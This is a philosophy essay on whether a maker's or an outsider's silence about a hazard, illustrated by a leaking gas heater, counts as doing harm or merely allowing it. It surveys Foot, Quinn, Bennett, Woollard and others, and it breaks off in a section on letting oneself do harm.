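# Whether failing to warn of a technological hazard is merely allowing harm

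## The question and the distinction behind it

A duty to warn is a duty to tell people about a danger they do not know of. Moral philosophers disagree about what sort of duty it is. Many people think that causing harm is harder to justify than letting it happen, but knowing of a dangerous technology and saying nothing is hard to classify as either. Silence that only lets harm happen is a failure to help, which is often excusable, whereas very little excuses silence that is a way of harming people. The question comes up for makers of medicines, cars and household appliances, and for companies that develop advanced AI, because any of them may learn of a fault before the people exposed to it do.

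### The heater case

Suppose a firm makes and sells several thousand gas heaters for living rooms. It tested the heater with ordinary care and had no reason to think it dangerous. Two years later, when the model is out of production, a laboratory test on a used heater shows that a valve can wear and leak carbon monoxide into the room. The gas has no colour or smell, so the owners are unlikely to notice the fault. According to *What is carbon monoxide (CO) and how is it produced?*, a page from the CPSC, the American product-safety regulator, carbon monoxide from consumer products other than vehicles, including faulty room heaters, kills more than 200 people a year in the United States. A letter to the buyers would be enough, since anyone who read it would turn the heater off, but nobody sends one. That winter a valve leaks and the gas kills a family.

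The case has four variants, which differ in who stays silent and what else that party has done:

- The outsider is an engineer with no tie to the firm who happens to see the test result. The firm never sees it, and nobody else who knows of it will speak.
- The maker is the firm itself. It receives the result, files it and says nothing. It never made any special claim about the heater's safety.
- The reassuring maker does the same, but it had advertised the heater as safe to leave burning overnight. It believed this when it printed the advertisement.
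- The silencing maker made no such claim. However, the employee who ran the test wants to write to the buyers, and the firm threatens her with dismissal and a lawsuit until she gives up.

The case would be too easy if the firm had known of the fault when it sold the heaters, or had kept selling them after it found out. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous. They did not want anyone to die, but she takes it as obvious that law and morality would both treat them as murderers. A firm that kept selling a heater it knew to be deadly would be in much the same position, whatever it said or failed to say.

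Real cases tend to involve both selling a hazardous product and failing to warn about it. A defect in Beko gas cookers caused five deaths from carbon monoxide poisoning, in incidents in 2010 and 2013. According to ITV's *Coroner criticises Beko for 'serious errors' over faulty cookers* (2020), the coroner blamed the company for failing to act promptly to halt the cookers' sale and for what it had not told trading standards officials. The invented case leaves out the selling, so anything wrong with the firm's conduct after the test must lie in its silence or its past.

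### Doing, allowing and omitting

To do harm is to be its author, for example by starting or sustaining the process that leads to it. To merely allow harm is to fail to prevent a harm one could have prevented, without being its author. Fiona Woollard, in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, illustrates the difference with a mountain rescuer who is driving two badly injured men to hospital. In one version, the rescuer sees a boulder rolling towards a third man, Charlie, but drives on because the two passengers would die if the rescuer stopped. In the other, the boulder blocks the road, and the rescuer pushes it onto Charlie because there is no other way to get through in time. Charlie dies and the two passengers live in both versions. The rescuer who drives on merely allows Charlie's death, while the one who pushes the boulder kills him, and Woollard assumes that most of us would accept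 only the first.

The word "merely" matters because some behaviour may both do and allow a harm, as the philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, such behaviour would not count as allowing for the purposes of the moral distinction. Nobody doubts that the maker of the heater allowed the family to die, so the dispute is over whether it also did them harm.

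An omission is different again. It is simply not performing some action, as when someone forgets to buy milk, an example from Clarke (2012), in *Absence of action*. Ordinary speech is somewhat stricter. According to *Omissions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Clarke argues in his book on the subject that people speak of an omission only where some norm, standard or ideal calls for the act. The broad sense is more useful for the heater, because the strict one would require first deciding whether anything called on the outsider to speak, which is a good part of the dispute.

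Someone can harm by an omission without merely allowing the harm, as an example from Foot suggests. An actor who does not turn up for a performance will usually spoil it, and it would be odd to say that he allowed it to be spoiled. Someone can also act and yet seem only to allow harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets beside the actor a case from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which someone rings her attorney to cancel a regular payment that would have fed a starving child. She seems only to let the child die. Philosophers still argue over how to classify both cases, but the cases are enough to show that we need a further argument before we can call saying nothing a mere allowing, even though it is plainly an omission.

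Foot classed failure to warn as a form of allowing. On her account, the central kind of allowing is forbearing to prevent, in which a sequence of events is already under way and someone who could step in does not. Her first example is a man who could warn another but allows him to walk into a trap. The example fits the outsider well, but it is harder to apply to the maker of the heater, who created the hazard, because it leaves out who set the trap.

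### The doctrine of doing and allowing

The doctrine of doing and allowing is the view that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing the same harm, other things being equal. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, the second part of her survey, Woollard gives examples of two kinds of reason that can justify allowing a harm but not doing it. One is the loss the agent would otherwise suffer. A person who would die by jumping into a river to save Bob may let him drown, but may not push Bob into the river to save her own life. The other is the good of a greater number. A rescuer may leave George in a fire to get Fred and Frieda out, but may not run George over on the way to them.

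On Foot's account, the doctrine rests on a difference between negative duties not to harm or interfere with others, such as the duty not to rob them, and positive duties to help or protect others, such as the duty to look after one's aged parents. She adapted the terms from the jurist John Salmond and deliberately extended "positive duty" to cover acts of charity, which people owe only in a loose sense, if at all. Positive duties therefore range from feeding one's own children to sending money abroad.

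None of this ranks people by how badly they have behaved. The philosopher Warren Quinn, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, points out that it takes less to justify the police entering a home without permission than to justify an ordinary citizen doing so. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, the worse of the two. In the same way, someone can accept the doctrine and still think that an outsider who kept quiet for no reason at all behaved abominably. (Some philosophers reject the doctrine altogether, and for them it matters much less on which side of the line the silence falls.)

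Several other differences are easy to mistake for this one, especially in stories about hazardous products, and the most familiar is intention. A driver who runs someone over without noticing has killed her, while a man who watches a child drown because he wants to inherit has let the child die. The outsider in the heater case might keep quiet because he hates the family. That would make him a worse man, but he still would not have put the gas in their living room.

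The distinction between doing and allowing harm also doesn't depend on how easily someone could have avoided the harm. Avoiding killing is often easier than avoiding letting someone die, but not always. Throwing a life preserver to a drowning person takes little effort, whereas a driver whose brakes have failed might have to cling to a tree to stop a light vehicle from rolling into a pedestrian. Writing to the heater's buyers would cost the firm a few thousand stamps. That makes its silence very hard to excuse, but doesn't by itself mean that the firm does harm rather than allows it.

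Probability also doesn't determine whether someone does harm or merely allows it, which matters here because most technological hazards are matters of chance. A poisoner who adds small doses to someone's meals has killed him if he dies, even if there was a 20% chance that the poison would not work. If only one person can water a plant and she doesn't, she makes its death certain without doing anything to it. If only one heater in a thousand ever leaks, the low odds affect how urgent a warning is, but not whether staying silent would count as killing someone or allowing a death.

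How outrageous the silence is also doesn't settle whether it does harm or merely allows it. Killing in self-defence is still killing, though most people accept it. Parents who fail to feed their child may only be letting the child die, but nobody accepts that. If "doing" just meant the worse way of being involved in a harm, the doctrine would be true by definition, and we could learn nothing from it about heaters or any other case.

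### The argument that silence is only a failure to help

The case for treating the duty to warn as a modest one takes four steps:

1. The silent party neither starts the process that harms people nor keeps it going.
2. So the silent party merely allows the harm.
3. Duties not to allow harm are positive duties, and these are weaker than duties not to do harm.
4. So the duty to warn is a comparatively weak one.

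The argument seems strongest when the silent party is the outsider. A worn valve and a gas flame produce the carbon monoxide, and he had nothing to do with either. The conclusion that he merely allowed the harm depends on a view about what counts as doing harm. According to Woollard, Foot seems at first to have thought that a person does harm only by starting the harmful sequence. She later added sustaining it, which means keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped. If those are the only two ways to do harm, someone who has done neither can at most have allowed it.

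The main support for the third step comes from cases in which the two sorts of duty conflict. Foot compares the driver of a runaway tram, who can only steer it from a track with five workmen on it to a track with one, with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. The numbers are the same, but we expect the driver to steer towards the one and are appalled at the judge. Foot argues that the driver must injure somebody and should injure as few as he can, whereas the judge would be inflicting an injury in order to bring aid. Even the strictest positive duties seem to give way to the duty not to injure. The duty to feed one's starving children is about as strict as a duty to help can be, but it does not permit murdering someone to get the food.

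A duty is comparatively weak if it requires less sacrifice or if weaker competing reasons can override it. Suppose the outsider would lose his job for revealing a confidential test, or could reach the family in time only by abandoning two injured people he was driving to hospital. If the argument is sound, these reasons count for more against his duty to warn than they would against someone else's duty not to release the gas. It does not follow that he may stay silent because he cannot be bothered. Foot adds that the duty to prevent others from inflicting injury can be very strict, even though the duty not to inflict it oneself is stricter.

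The last step is also open to doubt, because a particular positive duty can be strict even if positive duties are generally weaker than negative ones, as the example of parents and children shows. A critic could accept the first three steps and still hold that something about the maker, perhaps its special knowledge, makes its duty to warn one of the stricter positive duties.

The four main replies go further, and each rejects a different part of the argument. One is that the maker put the heater in the house, so the claim that the firm did not start the harmful process looks false when its whole history is considered. A defender can answer that the sale started the process and the later silence did not, but it is then harder to say that the silence "merely" allowed harm. Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* discusses an example from the philosopher Jason Hanna, in which a poisoner put poison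 in a teapot in the morning and could still warn the victim before tea. Failing to warn would not be a second killing, but it still seems harder to justify than merely allowing a death. The literature calls this letting oneself do harm.

Another reply is that the silencing maker enabled harm, meaning that it removed a barrier that would have stopped a harm already on its way. By threatening its employee, it took away a warning that would have saved the family. Someone who gives this reply can accept the first premise and deny that "merely allows" follows from it, but they must answer Foot, who counted removing obstacles as a kind of allowing.

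The reply from deception by omission is compatible with the claim that the silence merely allows the poisoning. According to this reply, someone who knowingly lets the buyers keep a false belief has deceived them, and the duty not to deceive is a negative one. If so, the third premise is irrelevant, because the silent party has broken a second duty, which is not a duty to prevent harm.

The case of the reassuring maker again raises doubts about the first premise. The family left the heater burning overnight because the advertisement said they could. If their confidence is part of the process that killed them, then a firm that encouraged that confidence and never corrected it arguably did help to keep the process going. All of these arguments are hard to apply to the outsider. He didn't make the heater, promise anything or silence anyone, and even the charge of deception seems weak because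 he never dealt with the buyers.

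## How the main theories classify silence

The argument that silence is only a failure to help depends on a view about what it takes to do harm. Philosophers have proposed several such views, each with its own test. The tests mostly agree about someone who pushes a boulder onto a man or drives past him, but silence about a hazard is harder to classify, whether it is the outsider's or the maker's. The maker also built the heater, which may matter a great deal, but a test of its silence has to leave that aside.

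Doing harm can't be distinguished from allowing it simply by saying that only doing causes harm, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, most current theories of causation count failures to act as causes. On a simple counterfactual theory, a failure to act causes a death if the death would not have happened had the person acted, so an owner who never waters a houseplant causes it to die. By the same test, the outsider's silence and the maker's silence both caused the deaths of the family with the heater, who would have lived if either had written to them. A theory that separates doing from allowing therefore has to distinguish between ways of causing harm.

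### What would have happened without the silent party

On the simplest test, an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent never existed, and merely allows it if it would have happened anyway. Shelly Kagan discusses this test, though he is a critic of the whole distinction between doing and allowing harm. The family would have died even if the outsider had never existed, so he merely allowed their deaths. But the firm did them harm, because without it there would have been no heater and they would have lived.

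The test reaches this verdict against the firm for the wrong reason. Kagan imagines a prince who has wasted everything his father left him and asks his elder brother, who is now king, to feed him. The king turns him away, and the prince starves. If the new king had never existed, his brother would have inherited the throne and eaten well, yet the new king clearly only lets him die. His existence makes a difference because it kept his brother from the throne, which has nothing to do with the refusal. Similarly, the firm's existence makes a difference because it built the heater. That would still be true if the firm had written to every buyer the day after the heater was tested and the family had thrown the letter away, so the test can't be measuring the firm's silence.

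Another flaw in Kagan's wording is that it makes the answer depend on whether the victim would have been better off without the agent. A king who stabs his wife in the leg while saving her from choking leaves her better off overall, but he still does harm by stabbing her. Woollard's survey, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, suggests asking about the particular harm instead. Otherwise, if the heater had once saved the family from freezing, the test might not count poisoning them as doing harm.

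Narrower tests cover only the period of the silence. The philosopher Alan Donagan asked whether the harm would still have occurred if the agent had not intervened, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests imagining the agent asleep or in a trance. Suppose everyone at the firm had fallen asleep on the morning the result arrived and slept until spring. Nobody would have written, and the family would still have died. On Donagan's test, the firm's silence merely allows the deaths, as the outsider's does.

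Bennett objects to Donagan with the case of Henry, whose arm is about to spasm, hit a button and set off an alarm. Henry suppresses the spasm. Donagan's test implies that he makes the alarm stay silent, though he seems only to refrain from setting it off. The same problem can arise when someone keeps quiet about a hazard. If the outsider sat opposite the family on a bus and would blurt out the warning if he relaxed, Donagan's test implies that he would do harm by holding his tongue, whereas a colder man who never felt like speaking would merely allow it. This is an odd distinction, because the man who struggles to stay silent is, if anything, the more decent of the two.

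A more damaging example comes from Frances Howard-Snyder. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed home sick, his colleague Hans would have tortured the same victim in the same way at the same time. The death would have happened without Franz, so these tests imply that he merely allowed it, which is absurd. A defender might reply that a death at Hans's hands would have been a different death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this reply in a note because the reply assumes that the test counts Franz as a killer, which is the point in dispute.

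Woollard traces the problem to what she calls the difference assumption, the idea that people who do or allow a harm must make the difference to whether it happens. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* shows that this is false by adapting another of Howard-Snyder's examples. An assassin called Sassan shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits across the street in case Sassan hesitates. If Baxter has a bulletproof shield, Sassan cannot stop him, and Victor will die whatever Sassan does, but Sassan still kills Victor by shooting him.

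Doing harm does not become allowing harm because someone else would have done it. If a company sells a heater it knows to be deadly, and its customers die, it has not merely let them die, even if a competitor was about to sell them the same thing. The competitor's plans may affect how much good the company would have done by holding back, but not whether it did harm. This reasoning does not, however, show that staying silent is doing harm. If nobody else in the outsider's laboratory would have written a warning either, that neither excuses his silence nor makes it a killing.

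Woollard also finds a better use for the tests, which is to ask whether a fact about someone's behaviour would still have been true if that person had never existed. If Sassan had never existed, it would not be true that he pulled a trigger, so pulling the trigger is an action. It would still be true that he did not shoot Baxter, so that is an inaction. Asking the same question about the maker removes the odd result. If the firm had never existed, it would not be true that it sold the buyers a heater, but it would still be true that it sent them no letter. Its silence is therefore an inaction, whatever we say about the sale.

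None of this shows that the firm bears little responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bennett thinks it is a muddle to treat someone who leaves nature to take its course as no more answerable for the result than if he had not been there. Someone who could have prevented the harm and chose not to has exercised agency in a way that we can judge, unlike someone who was never there.

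### Whether silence keeps a harmful sequence going

Foot's *Killing and Letting Die* instead starts with the harm and works backwards. Foot points out that we think of a death as the result of a particular sequence of events, which is why a coroner can tell us what someone died of. On her account, someone who starts the sequence or keeps it going is "the agent" of the harm, and so does harm. Someone who enables the sequence or forbears to prevent it merely allows harm.

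Foot accepts that the sequence is not always easy to identify. In one example, a man setting off into the desert has two enemies. One has bored a hole in his water barrel and the other has filled it with brine, so it is hard to say which of them started the sequence that kills him. The sequence is easier to identify in the heater case, where the family died of carbon monoxide from a worn valve. The outsider had no part in that and only forbore to prevent it. The maker's silence did not initiate the leak either, since the valve would have worn out whether or not anyone knew about it, and filing the result removed no barrier. The remaining question is whether the silence sustained the sequence or was only another case of forbearing to prevent it.

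There is a reasonable argument that failing to warn a family about a worn valve in their gas heater sustains the sequence that harms them, meaning that it keeps the sequence going when it would otherwise end. The valve hurts nobody while the heater is off. Gas reaches the family only because they light the heater every evening, and they do that because they don't know about the valve. A letter warning them would end the sequence.

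The classification depends on what "otherwise" means. If it means "if the firm had written", then the firm sustained the sequence, but so did the outsider, whose letter would have worked equally well, and so does anyone who watches a swimmer drown with a life preserver in reach. Every case of forbearing would count as sustaining, and Foot's distinction would disappear. If "otherwise" means "if the firm had contributed nothing", the family would have kept lighting the heater anyway. Only this second reading preserves her account, and it implies that bare silence is only forbearing.

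The firm would have to add something to sustain the sequence, such as posting its customers a leaflet about cosy evenings by the heater, or sending a fitter who checks the thermostat but doesn't mention the valve. It could not then defend itself by saying that the family lit the heater themselves. Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, retells an example from Bennett in which a servant innocently carries poisoned food to the victim. The poisoner still does the harm, because it comes about through the servant's action but not through the servant's will. Similarly, the family lit the heater to keep warm, without choosing to be poisoned.

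A firm might also stay silent because it wants the heaters in use. Suppose a gas supplier pays it a commission on every bottle of gas the heaters burn. (The example uses a commission because a firm that sold the gas itself would be fuelling the heaters.) On Foot's account, this motive does not change the classification, because wanting a sequence to continue is not the same as keeping it going. Foot does hold that deliberately letting a beggar die so that his body can be used for medicine is impermissible, but in that case the agent aims at the death. The firm wants its customers to burn gas and gains nothing from their deaths.

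Foot's account has trouble specifying how the agent must relate to the harmful sequence. Quinn describes a man who usually stokes his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour freezes to death. He has let the neighbour die, but it seems odd to say that a deadly sequence was already under way when he left. The philosopher Samuel Rickless replies that the worsening weather and the neighbour's frailty were already a threat. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, what matters is whether the sequence is "appropriately independent" of the agent, rather than which came first. Woollard admits that Foot never explains this kind of independence. It can't be causal independence, because an agent neither does nor allows a harm that would have unfolded identically whatever he did.

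The gap matters for the maker but hardly affects the outsider. Foot contrasts a sequence we originate with one we allow to continue, and adds that the latter is "of course something that did not start by our agency". A leak in the firm's own heater arguably did start by the firm's agency, though innocently. So the maker's silence does not clearly count as allowing under Foot's wording, even if nothing in the silence itself makes it a doing.

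### The passenger who leaves the train running

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, criticises Foot's account and makes the distinction between action and inaction central. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents his test, people do harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and merely allow it if that contribution is an inaction. The mountain rescuer who leaves Charlie to the boulder is acting, since he is driving two men to hospital, but the driving helps explain Charlie's death only by explaining why nobody rescued him. The failure to rescue is therefore the more direct contribution, and the rescuer merely allows the death.

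The outsider's silence falls into the same category. He puts the test report back in its folder, catches his bus and goes to bed, but these actions are relevant to the family's deaths only because he does them instead of writing. The same is true when the maker files the result, since the buyers would have known no more if the firm had left the report on a desk.

However, Quinn thinks a person can sometimes kill without acting, because an object acts for him. A passenger is on a train heading towards some drowning people he wants to save, and he notices someone tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train, but he lets it run because he wants it to take him to them. Quinn believes the passenger kills the person on the track, because the train acts for him. In his view, the passenger would not have killed anyone if he had let the train run for some other reason and would not have minded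 somebody else stopping it.

The firm with the gas commission seems to fit this case closely. The burning heater takes the place of the train, and the firm could stop it by sending a letter. It doesn't send one because it wants the heaters to keep burning, and it would be dismayed if a newspaper published the warning. Like the passenger, the firm does not want anyone hurt. But the passenger wanted the train to keep moving, and its movement killed someone. If he counts as having killed that person, it is hard to see why the firm would not count as killing the people its heaters poison.

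Quinn's account classifies a firm differently if it keeps quiet out of embarrassment or to save on postage. Such a firm would be glad if every owner switched to electric heating. It does not stay silent in order to keep the heaters running, so for Quinn it merely lets the family die. The same is probably true of a firm that fears lawsuits, because it can want to keep the fault secret without wanting the heaters to stay on.

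The motive does not seem enough to separate killing from letting die. Suppose the outsider owns shares in the gas supplier and stays silent to protect their price. He too wants the heaters to keep burning. He had no part in making them, but the passenger in Quinn's example had no part in building the train either. By Quinn's reasoning, owning a few shares would make the outsider a killer. The firm's contract raises a similar problem. If the supplier paid a commission per bottle, the firm would need the heaters to keep burning, and it would kill by staying silent. If the supplier paid a flat yearly fee for each registered owner, the firm would need only the registrations, and by the same silence it would let people die. The form of payment may tell us something about the directors, but it is strange for the difference between killing and letting die to depend on it.

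The exception may also cover too much. A man who watches a child drown in order to inherit wants the water to kill the child. Most people would say that he lets the child die, however wicked he is, so Quinn would have to explain why he does not count as acting through the water.

Perhaps the passenger's wish matters less than his use of the train, which he is riding as part of his plan. A firm that draws an income from the heaters uses them in a somewhat similar way, while the heir does not use the water for anything until he sees the child in it. But this revision changes the verdicts again, because a firm that earned the commission and kept quiet purely out of embarrassment would still be using the heaters, and so would presumably kill. Quinn's remark about the passenger's reasons implies the opposite. The train example shows that silence about something working for one's own benefit can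 be worse than an ordinary failure to help, but it doesn't give a stable rule for when such silence is a killing.

### Counting the ways to stay silent

Quinn also assumes that we can tell actions from inactions, but he never explains the difference. This makes silence hard to classify, because we can describe the same conduct in two ways. We can say that the firm did not write to its customers, which sounds like an inaction, or that it withheld the result and kept a secret, which sounds like an action.

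In *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) tries to separate what happens because someone did something from what happens because he didn't, without relying on the verbs used to describe his conduct. He calls these positive and negative instrumentality. To show why grammar can't settle the matter, he invents the verb "pormit", where to pormit a vehicle with a rock is not to put the rock in its path. Having an active verb for this omission doesn't turn it into an action. "Withhold" may be an ordinary English verb that works the same way.

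His test covers all the ways the person could have moved at the time. In one of his examples, a vehicle is rolling towards a cliff and a man kicks away a rock that would have stopped it. Very few of the movements open to him would have dislodged the rock, so the vehicle is destroyed because of what he did. In another, the rock lies near the vehicle's path and the man doesn't put it in the way. Almost anything he might have done would have had the same result, so the vehicle is destroyed because of what he didn't do.

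Bennett compares movements that are equally specific rather than counting them, because there are infinitely many on either side. Drifting north-east at five miles an hour and drifting south-west at seven, for example, are equally specific if each is defined within the same margins. For every movement that would kick the rock away, there is an equally specific near miss, in which the foot swings at slightly the wrong angle or a moment too late. The near misses therefore take up as much of the range of possible movements as the successful kicks, even before we add the movements that are nothing like a kick.

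The outsider's silence is negative on this test. He could have saved the family by writing, telephoning or knocking on their door, but nearly everything else he might have done that winter would have left them ignorant. The same is true of whoever at the firm could have sent the letter. Who built the heater and why anybody kept quiet make no difference.

Bennett (1983), in *Positive and Negative Relevance*, describes a case very like the outsider's. A woman dies in a fire at midnight because nobody telephoned to wake her. Bennett accepts that everyone, including the Emperor of Japan, was negatively relevant to her death, because he wants a distinction that does not depend on what people knew or whose job it was to help. He considers those questions afterwards, as possible excuses. Our excuse is that we had no reason to ring that number at that moment. The outsider, who had read the test result,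 does not have this excuse, and neither does the firm.

The usual objection to Bennett is that his count misclassifies people who keep still. In his own example, Henry is in a sealed room full of fine metallic dust. If he stays perfectly still, some of it will settle and close an electric circuit, with some enormous result, whereas any movement will keep the dust in the air. Stillness is the only way to bring about the result, so Bennett has to say that Henry brings it about positively. Quinn turned this into a pair of cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. In one, a bomb kills Bill if Henry keeps still. In the other, a motion detector sets off the bomb if Henry moves. It seems that Henry may keep still in the first case if that is necessary to save five other people, but may not move in the second to save five. Bennett's count classifies keeping still as positive and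 moving as negative, the reverse of what these judgments suggest.

Bennett replies that people wrongly assume stillness is always a way of not doing something, because in ordinary life it nearly always is. A good example supports him. If someone finds himself sitting on another person's chest and suffocates her by staying there, few people would say he merely lets her die. But this example does not resolve the difficulty with the dust case, where most people do think Henry merely lets the dust fall.

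A real silence can count as positive on Bennett's account when the secret is very hard to keep. Suppose that a director of the firm faces a suspicious journalist, and that an evasive answer, a pause or even a blush would lead to a story in the next day's paper. Only a narrow range of behaviour would keep the fault hidden, so the director's composure is positive and he keeps the family in ignorance by what he does. The outsider, whom nobody thinks to ask, remains on the negative side. This is partly right, because a person who works at keeping a secret does seem more involved in the result. But the director's composure would still count as positive if he were naturally impassive and had forgotten about the heater, so Bennett's count does not measure quite the right thing.

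Bennett would put the firm's silence on or near the "allowing" side, but he would deny that this negative classification weakens the duty to warn. He thinks it obvious that having many ways to bring about a disaster, rather than few, could not reduce anyone's blame. On his view, the distinction seems important because harm is usually harder to avoid when most of what one might do would lead to it, and sending a letter is not hard. Bennett later conceded that he might not have found the distinction other people have in mind, but he still could not imagine anyone understanding his own version and giving it moral weight.

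### Who owns a warning

Woollard tries to say what makes something part of one of Foot's sequences. *If This Is My Body* holds that people do harm if some fact about their behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it, and merely allow harm if all such facts are only background conditions. When a boulder rolls down a hill and kills a man at the bottom, its rolling is part of the sequence, while the absence of a wall to stop it is a background condition. Woollard calls facts that are part of a sequence substantial. Positive facts, or facts that something is the case, are substantial, and negative facts normally are not.

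A positive act can still be a mere condition if it matters only because of an absence. For example, Bob has parked his own car where it would stop a boulder from killing someone, and he drives it away to get himself to hospital. His driving matters to the victim only because the car is no longer there, so Bob merely allows the death.

The outsider merely allows the harm, because his failure to write is a negative fact that matters only because of another negative fact, that the family did not know about the valve. The maker also seems merely to allow the harm, but its silence might fall under either of the two kinds of negative fact that Woollard says can be part of a harmful sequence.

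On Woollard's account, a negative fact can be substantial if it runs contrary to what people normally take for granted. Blair (2015), in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her later book, uses this to explain why Foot's missing actor spoils the performance: audiences presuppose that actors will turn up, so his absence is substantial. Owners of heaters may similarly presuppose that a manufacturer will tell them if it finds a deadly fault, but nobody presupposes that a stranger will. The manufacturer's silence could therefore be part of the sequence leading to harm while the stranger's could not, which would be the result many people want.

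Every link between the behaviour and the harm must also be substantial. The actor's absence leads to the cancellation of the performance, which is a positive event. The firm's silence leads first to the family's ignorance, and people are often unaware of hidden faults. A critic of the firm would have to argue that this ignorance was abnormal too, because someone had already found the fault and the owners would ordinarily have heard about it.

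Blair raises a further problem for Woollard's account. In an example from Woollard's book, a woman removes the brake cable from her own car, and a thief steals the car and dies. She seems to have done him harm, and Woollard explains this by saying that people expect cars to have brakes. Blair imagines a place where owners remove brake cables so often that every thief knows the risk. A missing cable is not unusual there, so Woollard's account seems to imply that the woman merely allows the death. By the same reasoning, a heater manufacturer that stays silent about a fault would do harm in an honest industry but merely allow it in one where every firm hides faults. We could avoid this result by asking what people are entitled to expect from a manufacturer instead of what they do expect. But then we would need to know whether the firm had a duty to warn before we could classify its silence,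 and we were supposed to use the classification to determine how strong that duty is.

The other sort of negative fact concerns barriers that belong to the victim. Woollard holds that Bob does harm if he drives away the victim's car instead of his own, even though the boulder rolls through the same empty space, because she sees doing harm as a way of intruding on what belongs to someone else. So it matters whether safety information could belong to the people it would protect.

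Woollard does not require legal ownership. A borrowed car counts as belonging to the borrower for the time being, and according to Blair it is enough that the victim has a claim to the barrier that does not rest on need. The buyers of the heater may have such a claim. They paid for an appliance to use at home, and it is natural to think that the price included whatever the maker knew, or came to know, about using it safely. A guest who sits by the heater for an evening needs the information as much as they do but has not paid for anything. If this is right, the buyers have a claim against the firm but not against the outsider, who would be helping them with something of his own.

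Information does not easily fit Woollard's account of belonging, however. The core of belonging, for Woollard, is control over who uses a thing and the ability to exclude others. The buyers could hardly forbid the firm to know about its own valve, or stop it from telling the guest. The firm also paid for the test and owns the report. The buyers' claim looks more like a right to be told, which is a right to someone else's help. If every such right made the information the holder's property, many ordinary failures to help would count as doing harm.

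Even if the information belongs to the buyers, the firm does not necessarily do harm by saying nothing. Ownership makes the absence of the barrier part of the harmful sequence, but Woollard also requires that the relevant fact about the agent's behaviour be substantial. Bob does something to the victim's car when he drives it away, whereas the firm has only failed to hand something over. One could answer that the firm's failure to hand over the buyers' own information is a fact about their property as well as about the firm, and it is not clear from Woollard's rules which description should count. Ownership would better support the charge of doing harm against someone who took a warning out of the buyers' letterbox, because he would be removing a barrier that they already had.

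Woollard makes one more amendment, to deal with guns. In most guns, pulling the trigger releases a catch called the sear, which has been holding back a spring. If the sear were only a barrier belonging to the gunman, he could shoot someone and merely allow the death. Woollard answers that the sear is part of what threatens the victim, so the gunman is making his own property do harm. This reasoning does not apply to the maker of the heater, because the heater belonged to the family by the time it leaked, and even a rented one would have belonged to them in Woollard's sense. The firm's remaining connection with the heater is having made it, which raises the separate question of what people owe to those they have endangered.

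Woollard's account also raises a worry unrelated to silence. Blair points out that stabbing someone in the heart kills by way of absences, because blood stops flowing and none reaches the brain. Carbon monoxide also kills by an absence, since it keeps the blood from carrying enough oxygen. If a negative link makes the earlier behaviour a background condition, even someone who deliberately piped the gas into the house might merely allow the deaths. Woollard can reply that we normally presuppose a working supply of blood and oxygen, but that brings back the problem of places where the abnormal has become routine.

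The table gives each theory's verdict on the two silences, apart from anything the maker did before the test.

| Theory | When someone does harm | Outsider | Maker | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence test, discussed by Kagan | The harm would not have happened if the agent had never existed | Allows | Does harm, but only because it built the heater | The king and his brother; Franz |
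| Donagan | The harm would not have happened if the agent had been unable to act | Allows | Allows | Henry's spasm; Franz |
| Foot | The agent initiates or sustains the harmful sequence | Allows | Allows, unless it adds something that keeps the heaters in use | Unclear when a sequence is independent of the agent |
| Quinn | The agent's most direct contribution is an action, or that of an object acting for the agent | Allows | Allows, unless it wants the heaters to keep burning | Too much depends on motive |
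| Bennett | Few of the agent's possible movements would have led to the harm | Allows | Allows, unless the secret is very hard to keep | Henry and the dust; Sassan |
| Woollard | A fact about the agent's behaviour is part of the harmful sequence | Allows | Allows, unless silence is abnormal or, perhaps, the information belongs to the buyers | What counts as normal can change for the worse |

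## Silence about a danger one has made

Most of these theories classify the maker's silence, taken by itself, the same way as the outsider's. But the maker built and sold the heater, and many people would say that this gives it a duty to warn that a stranger doesn't have. This is the problem of letting oneself do harm, which means failing to stop a harm that one's own earlier or later conduct will otherwise cause.

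### The poisoned teapot

The closest case in the philosophical literature to a maker's failure to warn is Jason Hanna's Poisoner, in which the woman who poisoned the teapot can still warn the man who will drink from it. (Some works date his paper to 2014 and others to 2015.)

At noon the poisoning has not killed anybody, and it will become a killing only if the poisoner does nothing that afternoon. The heater's maker is in a similar position, though its earlier act was a sale and the interval is two years rather than a few hours. The obvious difference is that the firm did not know the heater was dangerous when it sold it.

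Suppose two strangers are drowning in a pond, and the poisoner has time to save them or to warn the man, but not both. A passer-by who could save either the two or the one should normally save the two. But it seems the poisoner must warn her own victim, and Hanna thinks this holds even if five people are drowning. If her silence merely allowed harm, she would be choosing between letting one person die and letting five die, and she should let the one die. So her silence seems harder to justify than merely allowing harm.

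Now suppose that five people are about to drink from the pot, and she can reach them in time only by driving over an innocent man who lies unconscious on a narrow mountain road. It seems that she may not do this, even to save five people from her own poison. If staying silent were as hard to justify as killing, she would be choosing between killing one and killing five, and she should kill the one. So her silence also seems easier to justify than doing harm.

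The philosopher Ingmar Persson has names for these two ideas. The "self-other divide" gives special weight to dangers that come from one's own conduct, which explains why the poisoner should leave the strangers in the pond. The "present-self focus" gives special weight to what one does now, which explains why she may not drive over the man on the road.

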